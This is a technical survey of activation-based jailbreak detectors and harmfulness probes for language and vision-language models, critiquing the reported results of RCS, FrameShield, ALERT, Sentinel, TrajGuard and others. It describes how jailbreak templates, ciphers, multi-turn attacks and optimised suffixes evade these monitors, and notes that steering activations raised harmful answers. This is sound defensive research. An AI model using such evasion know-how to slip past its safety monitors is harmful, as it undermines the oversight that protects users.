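An anomaly detector that flags whatever lies far from its reference set will also flag harmless inputs that are new to it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows this with JailDAM, an earlier detector for models that accept both images and text. JailDAM learns to reconstruct harmless inputs and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 in its original test to 0.706 when the test added harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, including questions about medical images. JailDAM still caught 94.5% of attacks, but the share of its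 alarms that were for real attacks fell from 94.9% to 56.9%.

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) addresses this by also measuring the distance to known malicious inputs. It has three steps:

1. Choose a layer. The researchers compare layers on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with almost the same wording, and prefer layers where the two groups lie far apart relative to their spread. The best ones were in the middle of the network.
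2. Compress the activation. A small network reduces the last token's activation to 256 numbers. Its training draws examples from the same dataset together and pushes the harmless and malicious groups apart.
3. Subtract two distances. One version, MCD, takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless cluster and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious one. Another, KCD, does the same with the distances to the 50th nearest harmless and malicious examples.

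The benefit is easiest to see with invented distances.

| Input | Distance to harmless cluster | Distance to malicious cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless question | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Harmless question on a new subject | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Jailbreak similar to known attacks | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Jailbreak unlike any known attack | 10 | 12 | −2 |

The first distance alone makes the harmless question on a new subject look more suspicious than the familiar sort of jailbreak. The difference between the two distances correctly ranks the jailbreak as more suspicious, because being far from both classes no longer counts as evidence of malice. If each class is a single Gaussian cluster and both have the same covariance, the log-likelihood ratio is half the difference between the squared distances, which always has the same sign as MCD's score. MCD therefore approximates a test of which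 class the input is more likely under.

In the last row, an attack unlike any in the training data gets the same score as the unfamiliar harmless question, and the detector lets both through. RCS raises fewer false alarms than an anomaly detector but is less able to catch unfamiliar attacks.

To measure how much it loses, the researchers trained on two families of attack from JailbreakV-28K, a benchmark of jailbreaks for vision-language models, and tested on a third. The table shows results for the whole test set, which also includes attacks from other sources. Half of the test inputs are harmless. The RCS figures are averages over 20 runs.

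| Protected model | Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate encoder) | JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| None (separate encoder) | JailDAM with a contrastive score | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B, layer 16 | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B, layer 16 | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
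| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | KCD | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from adding the contrast to JailDAM, since the encoder stayed the same. The false positive rates are high partly because the researchers set the threshold on data held out from training, and it evidently did not carry over well to the test data. They suggest that an operator could choose a threshold that gives less than 1% false positives and keeps recall high, but an AUROC near 0.99 doesn't guarantee that such a threshold exists.

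The detectors missed conversations that approach a harmful goal over several innocent-looking turns. Detection improved greatly when the training data included five to ten such conversations, but someone has to notice a new attack before collecting even these few examples.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) looks for anomalies in only part of the activation. It treats a prompt as a goal, such as cheating in an online exam, presented in a framing, such as a scene in a film script. Attacks like PAIR keep the goal and change the framing until the model complies. If a detector could isolate the framing, the variety of goals would no longer obscure it.

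They started from PAIR jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and had GPT-4.1 write versions with the same goal in new framings and the same framing around new goals. With the bare requests added, the collection, GoalFrameBench, contains 6,269 prompts. A small network called ReDAct then learns to turn an activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing, while the language model stays frozen. Its training minimises

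L = L_contrastive + λ₁ L_orth + λ₂ L_recon

The first term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing, and pushes others apart. The second penalises similarity between a prompt's goal vector and its framing vector. The third requires that the original activation can be recovered from these two vectors, so that the network cannot discard information.

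The goal and framing vectors are only partly separated. On Llama-3-8B, differences in goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, but also 18% of the variance in the framing vectors. Differences in framing explained only slightly more of the variance in the framing vectors, at 22%. Farzam and colleagues do not aim for complete independence, because a coherent prompt needs a framing that suits its goal.

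The FrameShield detector uses the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts as its reference set. It rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, then drops the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variance. A prompt's score is the squared length of what remains of its vector. Keeping every direction would give the squared Mahalanobis distance, but with those directions dropped, the score in effect measures only deviations in directions where harmless framings hardly vary. If those framings are roughly Gaussian, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, and a threshold at its 95th percentile should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

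The reference set contains no harmful prompts, but ReDAct learned to recognize framing from both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The FrameShield-Crit variant also uses harmful prompts to choose which layer to read, while FrameShield-Last always reads the final layer. On GoalFrameBench, accuracy across eight models ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 for FrameShield-Last and from 0.74 to 0.94 for FrameShield-Crit. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, scored between 0.59 and 0.75.

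The accuracy and F1 scores allow a rough estimate of false positives if half the test prompts were attacks, as the scores suggest. By this estimate, FrameShield-Last caught about two thirds of attacks on Llama-3-8B and flagged fewer than one in ten harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, it caught nearly all attacks but flagged roughly 80% of harmless prompts, far above the intended 5%. Either the Gaussian assumption or the fit to the reference set must have failed badly on that model.

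Farzam and colleagues also tested detectors on the original PAIR jailbreaks, where FrameShield-Last had 96% accuracy with Llama-3-8B and Llama Guard had 60%. The two numbers are probably not comparable. Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test that contained only attacks, while FrameShield's imply that attacks made up less than a fifth of its test. On such a test, a detector that flagged nothing would have had more than 80% accuracy. FrameShield-Last had higher accuracy than JBShield on three of four models, but its F1 was no better on any of them.

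These jailbreaks were also the seeds for GoalFrameBench, so they are not an unseen kind of attack. The design might handle an unseen goal well when the style of framing is known. But if it separated framing from goal perfectly, it would give a harmless question framed as a film script the same score as a harmful one in the same framing. An operator would then need a second detector to assess the goal.

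### Learning from plain harmful requests

In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed ALERT, a detector trained on harmless prompts and undisguised harmful requests, but no jailbreak templates. The aim is to find features that differ between harmless and harmful prompts but change little when an attacker wraps the harmful request in a template.

Such features may be easier to find before the model combines them. In each layer's feed-forward network, two vectors are computed from the same input x and multiplied entry by entry:

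h = c ⊙ g, where c = W_c x and g = σ(W_g x)

Here c holds the "context features", g holds the "gating features" and σ is an activation function. If an entry is large in one vector and close to zero in the other, the product of the two values is close to zero and most of the information is lost. For each entry, Lin, Li and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the averages for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks lay from the average for harmful prompts. Among the 200 most promising entries of c and g, the harmless average was often more than one standard deviation away, but the jailbreak average never was. In the ordinary activations, neither average was that far away in any of the 200 most promising entries.

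ALERT takes both vectors from layer 4 and averages each over the prompt's tokens. It gives less weight to tokens whose features are far from those of typical harmless and harmful prompts, because such tokens tend to belong to the template. Two classifiers, one for each kind of feature, then jointly classify the prompt. ALERT is a harmfulness probe designed to work on disguised requests. It does the opposite of anomaly detection, because it treats the unusual parts of a prompt as noise and looks for a harmful request in the rest.

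ALERT uses layer 4, whereas MTK got better results in later layers and RCS favored middle ones. The difference may come from which tokens each detector uses. MTK and RCS use one token near the end of the prompt, and information from the rest of the prompt takes many layers to reach it. ALERT uses every token, so it can detect harmful words in early layers.

Lin, Li and colleagues tested detectors on three attacks: AutoDAN, CodeChameleon (which disguises requests as code) and an adaptive optimisation attack. ALERT's mean accuracy over three sets of requests was 96.3% on Llama-3-8B, 94.4% on Mistral-7B and 90.0% on Vicuna-7B. The next-best detector on each model averaged between 55.6% and 79.5%. On Llama-3-8B, replacing ordinary activations at layer 4 with gating and context features raised accuracy on AutoDAN from 49.0% to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%.

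Accuracy and F1 together again give an estimate of the false positive rate. On StrongREJECT, one of the three sets, six of the nine combinations of model and attack have an accuracy of 94.53% and an F1 of 94.81%. These figures fit a test of 128 prompts in which ALERT caught 64 attacks and made seven mistakes. If half the prompts were attacks, ALERT caught them all and flagged seven of the 64 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 11%. The weakest result, 68.4% accuracy against AutoDAN on XSTest with Vicuna-7B, corresponds to about 65% recall and a 28% false positive rate. All these rates are imprecise because there are so few prompts.

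The classifiers were not trained on the attacks used to test them, but their designers already knew about those attacks. Lin, Li and colleagues chose layer 4 after comparing AutoDAN prompts with plain ones, and also used jailbreaks to select the features and design the weighting. CodeChameleon is a better test of generalisation if it played no part in those choices. ALERT's accuracy on it was at least 84.8%.

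### Harmless prompts unlike the reference set

The four detectors use harmful data in quite different ways, which affects what "unseen" means in each test.

| Detector | Harmless data | Harmful data needed | What was new in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | About 40,000 instructions and chats | None | All harmful prompts | AUROC 0.98 on 46 HILL jailbreaks; 0.58–0.97 on the six "adversarial" sets |
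| RCS | Several image and text datasets | Malicious prompts, including other jailbreaks | One family of attack | 94–98% recall at 10–24% false positives |
| FrameShield | About 1,200 prompts from GoalFrameBench | Jailbreaks, to learn the framing vector | Mainly new combinations of goal and framing | Accuracy 0.58–0.94 |
| ALERT | Harmless half of its training set | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak templates | Mean accuracy 90–96% |

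The tests are more alike in their choice of harmless prompts. T3's safe test prompts always came from the same sources as its reference set, and FrameShield took its reference prompts from the benchmark used for its main test. Sharing a source can make the task easier than it looks. In a preliminary experiment for RCS, a plain Mahalanobis detector trained on 414 harmless examples from MM-Vet v2, a general test of vision-language models, reached an AUROC of 0.994 with LLaVA's activations. The harmless test examples were the rest of MM-Vet v2, so the detector only had to recognise that dataset.

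A similar detector using FLAVA, a separate encoder for images and text, reached 0.977 in that experiment. In a test that mixed harmless and malicious inputs from many sources, the best classifier on FLAVA's vectors fell to 0.617, while RCS, using the protected models' own activations, stayed above 0.96. The classifiers also differed, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a reason for caution about T3, which relies on separate encoders and has not been tested on such a mixture of harmless prompts.

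T3's results on code and foreign languages show the difficulty most clearly. Its AUROC was above 0.995 on harmful prompts about code, and the SVM version's was between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent signature across domains and languages. But the safe prompts in these tests were general instructions and conversations, with no matching set of harmless prompts about code or in each language. A detector that flagged all code, or everything in Japanese, could get the same scores, but it would be useless to programmers or Japanese speakers because it would also flag their harmless prompts.

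Detectors might also flag harmless long documents, because a contract or scientific article pasted into a prompt differs from a short instruction in length, vocabulary and layout. None of the results above include a false positive rate for harmless long documents, code or text in rarely used languages. JailDAM lost precision on unfamiliar images and questions, which suggests that the rate could be high for detectors that learn only from harmless data.

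A small share of unfamiliar harmless prompts can cause most of a detector's false alarms. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts are of a kind missing from the reference set and the detector flags 80% of those, they add four percentage points to the overall false positive rate. A detector set for 1% false positives on familiar prompts would then flag about 5% of all harmless prompts, and about four out of five false alarms would affect the small group of users who send the unfamiliar kind.

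## Tests of harmfulness probes on jailbreak prompts

Harmfulness probes trained only on plain requests catch most jailbreaks made from templates. In the clearest test, probes that read only the final prompt token missed between 13% and 36% of these jailbreaks. Reading more of the prompt, more layers or the model's answer seems to raise the detection rate. It is less clear whether the extra detections come from recognising harm, because the tests lack harmless requests disguised in the same way.

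### From activations to a score

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones that use similar alarming words. The procedure is typical of linear probes:

1. Run the labelled prompts through the model and record an activation for each at one layer. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens.
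2. Standardise each entry by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Find a weight vector w and an offset b that make σ(w·x + b) close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. Here x is the standardised activation and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score into a probability.
4. Choose the layer by holding out some of the training prompts and checking which layer separates them best.

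With 450 prompts and at least 3,584 entries per activation, many weight vectors would separate the training prompts perfectly. The fitting procedure picks a vector with small weights, whether or not that vector tracks harmfulness. Tsatsos's probes flagged as harmful 29–42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The score depends only on the component of x along w. A jailbreak template could therefore make an activation extremely unusual in every direction orthogonal to w without changing the score, while a modest shift against w would lower the score enough for the probe to miss the harmful request.

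A probe can also score every token, and those scores then have to be combined. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes to monitor a model's answers as it writes them. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, not single tokens, so during training they averaged the score w·x + b over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens. This prevents a single token with an unusually high score from causing the whole exchange to be classified as harmful. They also gave more weight in the training loss to the tokens that matter most for the label, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful.

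Some invented scores, where anything above 0 counts as harmful, show how much the choice of pooling matters.

| Prompt | Token scores | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean of three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question with one alarming word | −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | −1.2 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Harmful request followed by template text | −2, 3, 3, 3, −2, −2 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

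The last token's score misses the harmful request, and the maximum score flags both prompts. The mean classifies both correctly here, but ten more template tokens scoring −2 would lower the second prompt's mean to −1.1, and the harmful request would be missed. Only the window score still separates the two prompts when the template is long, and it would wrongly flag harmless prompts if they contained runs of high scores.

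Probes also differ in how they use activations from different layers. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from several layers into one long vector and learn a weight for every entry, while other designs average over layers or select a few.

### Wrapped requests at the final prompt token

Doda tested probes of the kind used in SafeSwitch, a defence that activates a separate refusal mechanism only when a probe at the final prompt token flags the prompt. The training data contained plain harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks. The test used held-out harmful requests from SorryBench, first unmodified and then inserted into jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which produced 900 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged by the final-token probe and by a second method that uses all the tokens of the user's text.

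| Model | Plain harmful, final token | Wrapped, final token | Harmless XSTest, final token | Wrapped, all tokens | Harmless XSTest, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The drop comes from the templates, since the requests are the same. The probes flagged at least 96% of plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests do not explain it. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed jailbreaks, but it would also flag more of XSTest's harmless questions, and the probes already flag between 23% and 36% of those.

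Doda also measured how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts the probes can use. The probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers, so only the part of it that lies in 64 directions can affect their output. Those directions capture only 2.4–3.5% of the squared length of the direction from harmless training prompts to missed jailbreaks, compared with 9.0–12.6% for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts. They would capture about 1.6% for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so the probes can use very little of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks. Allowing 1,024 numbers instead of 64 raised detection on Llama only from 72.2% to 78.0% and lowered it on OLMo3 from 63.6% to 55.7%. Extra capacity does not help much if the training data do not lead the probe to use the relevant directions.

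The probe fired on the original request in 279 of the 696 jailbreaks it missed, but firing somewhere in a prompt is weak evidence of harm. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 both within those requests and within XSTest's harmless questions, which is why taking the maximum over tokens did not work. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores elsewhere in the prompt may not mean the same thing.

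The method in the last two columns replaces the probe with a model of the path that activations take through the prompt:

1. Reduce each token's activation to 64 numbers with PCA.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts. Such a model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states (two in this case), each with its own typical activations.
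3. For a new prompt with activations z₁, …, z_T, compute how much better the harmful model explains the sequence, per token:

s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

Doda set the threshold on the training prompts alone. The method caught 94.4% of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed on Llama, 89.8% on Mistral and 94.5% on OLMo3. Its false positive rate on XSTest was less than half the probe's.

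These large reductions in both kinds of error do not establish that the method detects the harmful request itself. The score is an average over tokens, so a template several times longer than the request inside it contributes most of the total. For the prompt to score as harmful, the template's own tokens probably have to fit the harmful model better too. The harmless test prompts are short, undisguised questions, so a method that detected role-play instructions would do just as well on this test. It would also flag a cooking question inside the same template, but Doda did not test such prompts. The score may also depend on prompt length. Within each set of prompts, length and score have rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.48, but these do not account for the difference in length between XSTest questions and templates. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use,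 and lists length-controlled jailbreaks as future work.

### Predicting success is a different task

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would work. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the prompts on five models and used an automatic grader to identify which answers fulfilled the request. They report a total of 10,800 attempts, though 35 times 300 is 10,500.

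Every one of these prompts carries a harmful request, so a perfect harmfulness probe would flag them all and could not separate successful attacks from failed ones. A perfect predictor of success would not flag any of the failed attacks, even though they also carry harmful requests. The success predictor was also trained without harmless prompts, so its scores on them are unknown. If it learned to detect that the model is about to comply, it might well flag harmless questions, since the model complies with those too.

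The probes used activations at the final prompt token, averaged over all layers. When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, with equal numbers of successful and failed attacks, accuracy was above 80% on both Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% on the other two models. Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes on all but one of the most successful methods and tested them on the omitted method. The table shows mean accuracy on the omitted methods for a linear probe and two more flexible probes, a small transformer and a network with one hidden layer.

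| Model | Linear | Transformer | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 48% | 51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt rather than one universal weakness. The accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each attack method left out of training supplied at least 300 test prompts, which suggests that the test sets, unlike the training data, kept their natural proportion of successes. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful method worked on 14% of requests, so predicting failure every time would have been right at least 86% of the time. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures would tend to predict too many successes on such test sets, even if it ranked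 the prompts well. Reporting AUROC for each left-out method would help show whether low accuracy came from a badly placed threshold or a failure to generalise.

The flexible probes did not transfer to new attacks better than the linear probe, which was the most accurate on three of the five models. The flexible probes were more useful for changing behaviour. On plain harmful requests, pushing activations towards what the one-hidden-layer probe classed as success raised the average rate of harmful answers across the models from 21.0% to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. The probe had found something that influences compliance, which is closer to the refusal signal at the final prompt token than to an assessment of harm. Its poor transfer is therefore not evidence against detectors such as Latent Guard, which measure harmfulness at the last instruction token.

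### Sentinel and the choice of layers

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues present Sentinel, which combines activations from several layers. They first train a small probe on the last token's activations at every layer and keep the layers whose probes work well. From these, they drop any layer that responds to a range of jailbreak disguises in much the same way as one already chosen. They then train one classifier on the joined activations of the remaining layers, which for Llama-3.1-8B are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

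Probes from different depths are combined because different disguises defeat probes at different layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, a phrase placed before the harmful text, such as a statement that the content is fictional, left detection high in early layers but sharply reduced it in deeper ones. Phrases placed after the text mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers. In a related test, disguises that change the apparent meaning reduced the model's refusals by 41% but the middle-layer probes' performance by only 6%. All these disguises are single phrases or sentences, far simpler than most jailbreak templates.

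The training data are narrow. The 1,000 harmful examples are descriptions generated from sexually explicit images, and the 1,000 harmless ones are sentences of at most 20 words that a language model wrote about the warmth of home life. A classifier can separate these by detecting sexual content, without learning anything about malware or weapons.

Liu, He and colleagues ran their "adversarial robustness" tests of Sentinel on SneakyPrompt, I2P and MMA, three collections of prompts for image generators. Some of the prompts were written to evade the generators' filters. Sentinel's accuracy on these collections was between 88% and nearly 100% across six language models. Because the prompts are meant to produce forbidden pictures, the scores provide little evidence about attempts to make a language model answer a harmful question.

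Results were very different on a more varied set of tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text. Accuracy was about 84% on all six models, but about 84% of the set is harmful, so flagging every item would have scored the same. The published precision and recall imply that Sentinel flagged nearly everything, including between 91% and nearly 100% of the harmless items. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 5–26% of the harmful ones.

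This makes Sentinel's main result on language-model jailbreaks hard to interpret. Its accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 71.8% for JBShield, on a set that Liu, He and colleagues describe as 5,000 jailbreak prompts. A detector that flags nearly all unfamiliar text would also do well on such a set. Sentinel reached 97.0% in telling multi-turn jailbreaks from ordinary conversations, but the two came from different datasets, and any difference between the datasets could have helped.

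Liu, He and colleagues also ran an attack that optimised a suffix directly against the detector. It evaded a single-layer version every time, after 13.1 steps on average, and the full version in up to 58% of cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that accuracy stays above 94% "under adversarial attacks", which fits only the fixed prompts. The search lowered the detector's score without checking whether the model gave a harmful answer, so the 58% may include prompts that don't work as jailbreaks.

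### TrajGuard and the model's answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, look for jailbreaks after the model starts answering. They find that jailbreaks often overlap with harmless prompts in activation space at the end of the prompt, but that the activations drift towards those of harmful instructions as the model writes its answer. This is consistent with Chua and colleagues, who found a harmfulness signal in answers to disguised requests.

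TrajGuard measures the drift using reference sets of 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each new token at each of eight layers, it takes the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless set and subtracts the distance to the harmful one, much as RCS does for prompts. It then averages the result over eight tokens and all eight layers and smooths it further. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and has the same language model read the prompt and the partial answer and judge whether the answer is safe. If the model judges it safe, the score resets and the answer continues.

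The test applied 12 attacks, including GCG, PAIR, ciphers and role-play templates, to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the 12 attacks.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
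| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Liu, Liu and colleagues summarise this as a 95% defence rate, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. Of the attacks that succeed without a defence, TrajGuard stopped 96% on Llama-2-7B, 93% on Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 87% on Mistral-7B. It did worst against ciphers, only halving their average success rate across the models, from 29% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 did not reduce that rate at all.

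The separate safety classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard received only the prompt in this comparison, whereas TrajGuard's judge also received part of the answer. Some of TrajGuard's advantage may come from this extra text. A fairer comparison would also give Qwen3Guard the partial answer.

The activation score is not accurate enough to block answers by itself. TrajGuard raised Vicuna-7B's false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 point with it. A version that dropped the activations and ran the judge every 40 tokens also added 1.0 point, but it delayed each answer by 750 milliseconds instead of 190. Using the activations to choose when to call the judge therefore saves time. Liu, Liu and colleagues do not give attack success rates for these reduced versions, so it is unclear whether the activations also help catch attacks that the judge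 alone would miss.

All 12 attacks already existed, and none was designed to evade TrajGuard. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could shape the answer's activations to stay under the threshold, but leave that problem open.

### Position, depth and timing

The evidence for reading more than the final prompt token is the strongest of the three, because Doda used the same requests, models and training data for both methods. But the two methods also used different classifiers. Applying the same kind of likelihood comparison to the final token alone would show how much of the gain comes from the classifier and how much from reading more tokens.

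Sentinel's ablation suggests the opposite. Averaging activations over the whole prompt lowered its accuracy on SneakyPrompt from about 93% to 33%, which Liu, He and colleagues attribute to dilution of a signal concentrated near the end. But dilution should at worst make a classifier give every prompt the same label, which would score about 50% because about half the test set was harmless, so something else must have gone wrong. ALERT, which weights tokens instead of averaging them equally, improved when it used the whole prompt.

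The effect of layer depth is less consistent. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a linear probe at each layer on data that included jailbreaks, and accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. Kirch and colleagues found only a slight rise with depth. Sentinel's probes for Qwen3-4B worked well from the first layer, as expected if vocabulary alone is enough to identify explicit captions. The best depth seems to depend on how much processing the model needs before the two classes differ. The exact choice of layers does not seem critical against fixed prompts, since replacing Sentinel's chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%. Using several layers made a bigger difference against the optimised suffix, which always defeated detection based on a single layer.

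Waiting for the answer is a bigger drawback when the detector takes longer to flag a jailbreak. TrajGuard usually intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, roughly one or two sentences. For DeepInception, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, it took about 86 tokens on average in a test that capped answers at 128. Withholding that much text would delay the start of every answer.

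## Controlled tests of what probes have learned

Testing a probe on new prompts from the same sources as its training data cannot show whether it detects harm or some other difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers have therefore tested probes on unfamiliar datasets and changed a prompt's content while keeping its form. In these tests, probes trained on narrow data rely heavily on phrasing and vocabulary. But the activations can contain a usable signal of harm, and probes trained on better data recover some of it.

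### From one harmful dataset to another

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The probes used the last layer's activation at the last token. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was above 98% for every combination.

They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, together with either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged for three of the seven models. Dolly's prompts are harmless, so the percentage flagged there is the false positive rate.

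| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The worst of these results came from the probes for the two larger models when ForbiddenQuestions was the harmful training data. These probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which is worse than flagging prompts at random, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the results.

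Sentence form may be part of the cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands, so a probe could separate the two by flagging questions. Such a probe would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mainly commands, and flag some of the many harmless questions in Dolly.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how often its words or short phrases occur in each class. On the original task, where training and test prompts came from the same datasets, their accuracy was 0.84 to 1.00, usually above 0.95. If counting words is nearly enough to solve the task, high accuracy on it is not evidence that a probe detects harm, though the probes might have used different information from the classifiers.

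### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

To test the effect of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the request's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the rewritten requests as harmless.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench was 99.5% accurate on the original task but 20.6% accurate on the cleaned requests. Those requests are harmless, so the probe raised false alarms on 79.4% of them. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of cleaned requests.

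GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their harmless meaning. The probe's false positive rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 4.0%. Recovery was weakest for Gemma-3-4B on AdvBench, where the probe still flagged 17.3% of the rephrased requests.

The experiment shows that phrasing is often enough to make the probe flag a prompt, but it doesn't show whether harmful content also has an effect. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would test that. If the probe still flagged most of them but didn't flag the harmless versions, it would have to be using some of the harmful requests' content.

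The cleaned text is also slightly artificial, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer replacements that sound or look like the original words. Their instructions include turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The false positive rate on this text is therefore not an estimate of the rate on harmless requests from real users, which are more natural. Vocabulary also affects the probes, since they flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which were not written to copy the phrasing of a harmful dataset.

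Changing the layer or the classifier did not solve the problem. In tests on three models, the probes caught 23–33% of AdvBench with the first layer, 32–46% with a middle layer and 34–43% with the last. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned requests as the original classifier. Base models gave similar results to instruction-tuned ones. On unfamiliar data, the base models did better in two of the three comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as marginally better.

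They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. These checks do not support such a broad claim, because none changed the narrow training data. The checks also used only the last token, so a probe that reads the request itself might do better.

### Holding out whole datasets

Broader training data helps. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email or other text that the model will read. The harmless data include ordinary instructions and emails from Enron.

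Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17, then trained a linear probe on 16 of them and tested it on the other, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. This method is called leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Ordinary cross-validation splits each dataset between training and testing, so the probe can learn that prompts formatted like one source are malicious and prompts formatted like another are harmless.

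| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the gap may come from pooling scores across datasets to compute the AUROC. A separately trained probe scores each held-out dataset, and the probes' scores may not be on the same scale, so the pooled AUROC can be low even if each probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 percentage points on the six with official test splits.

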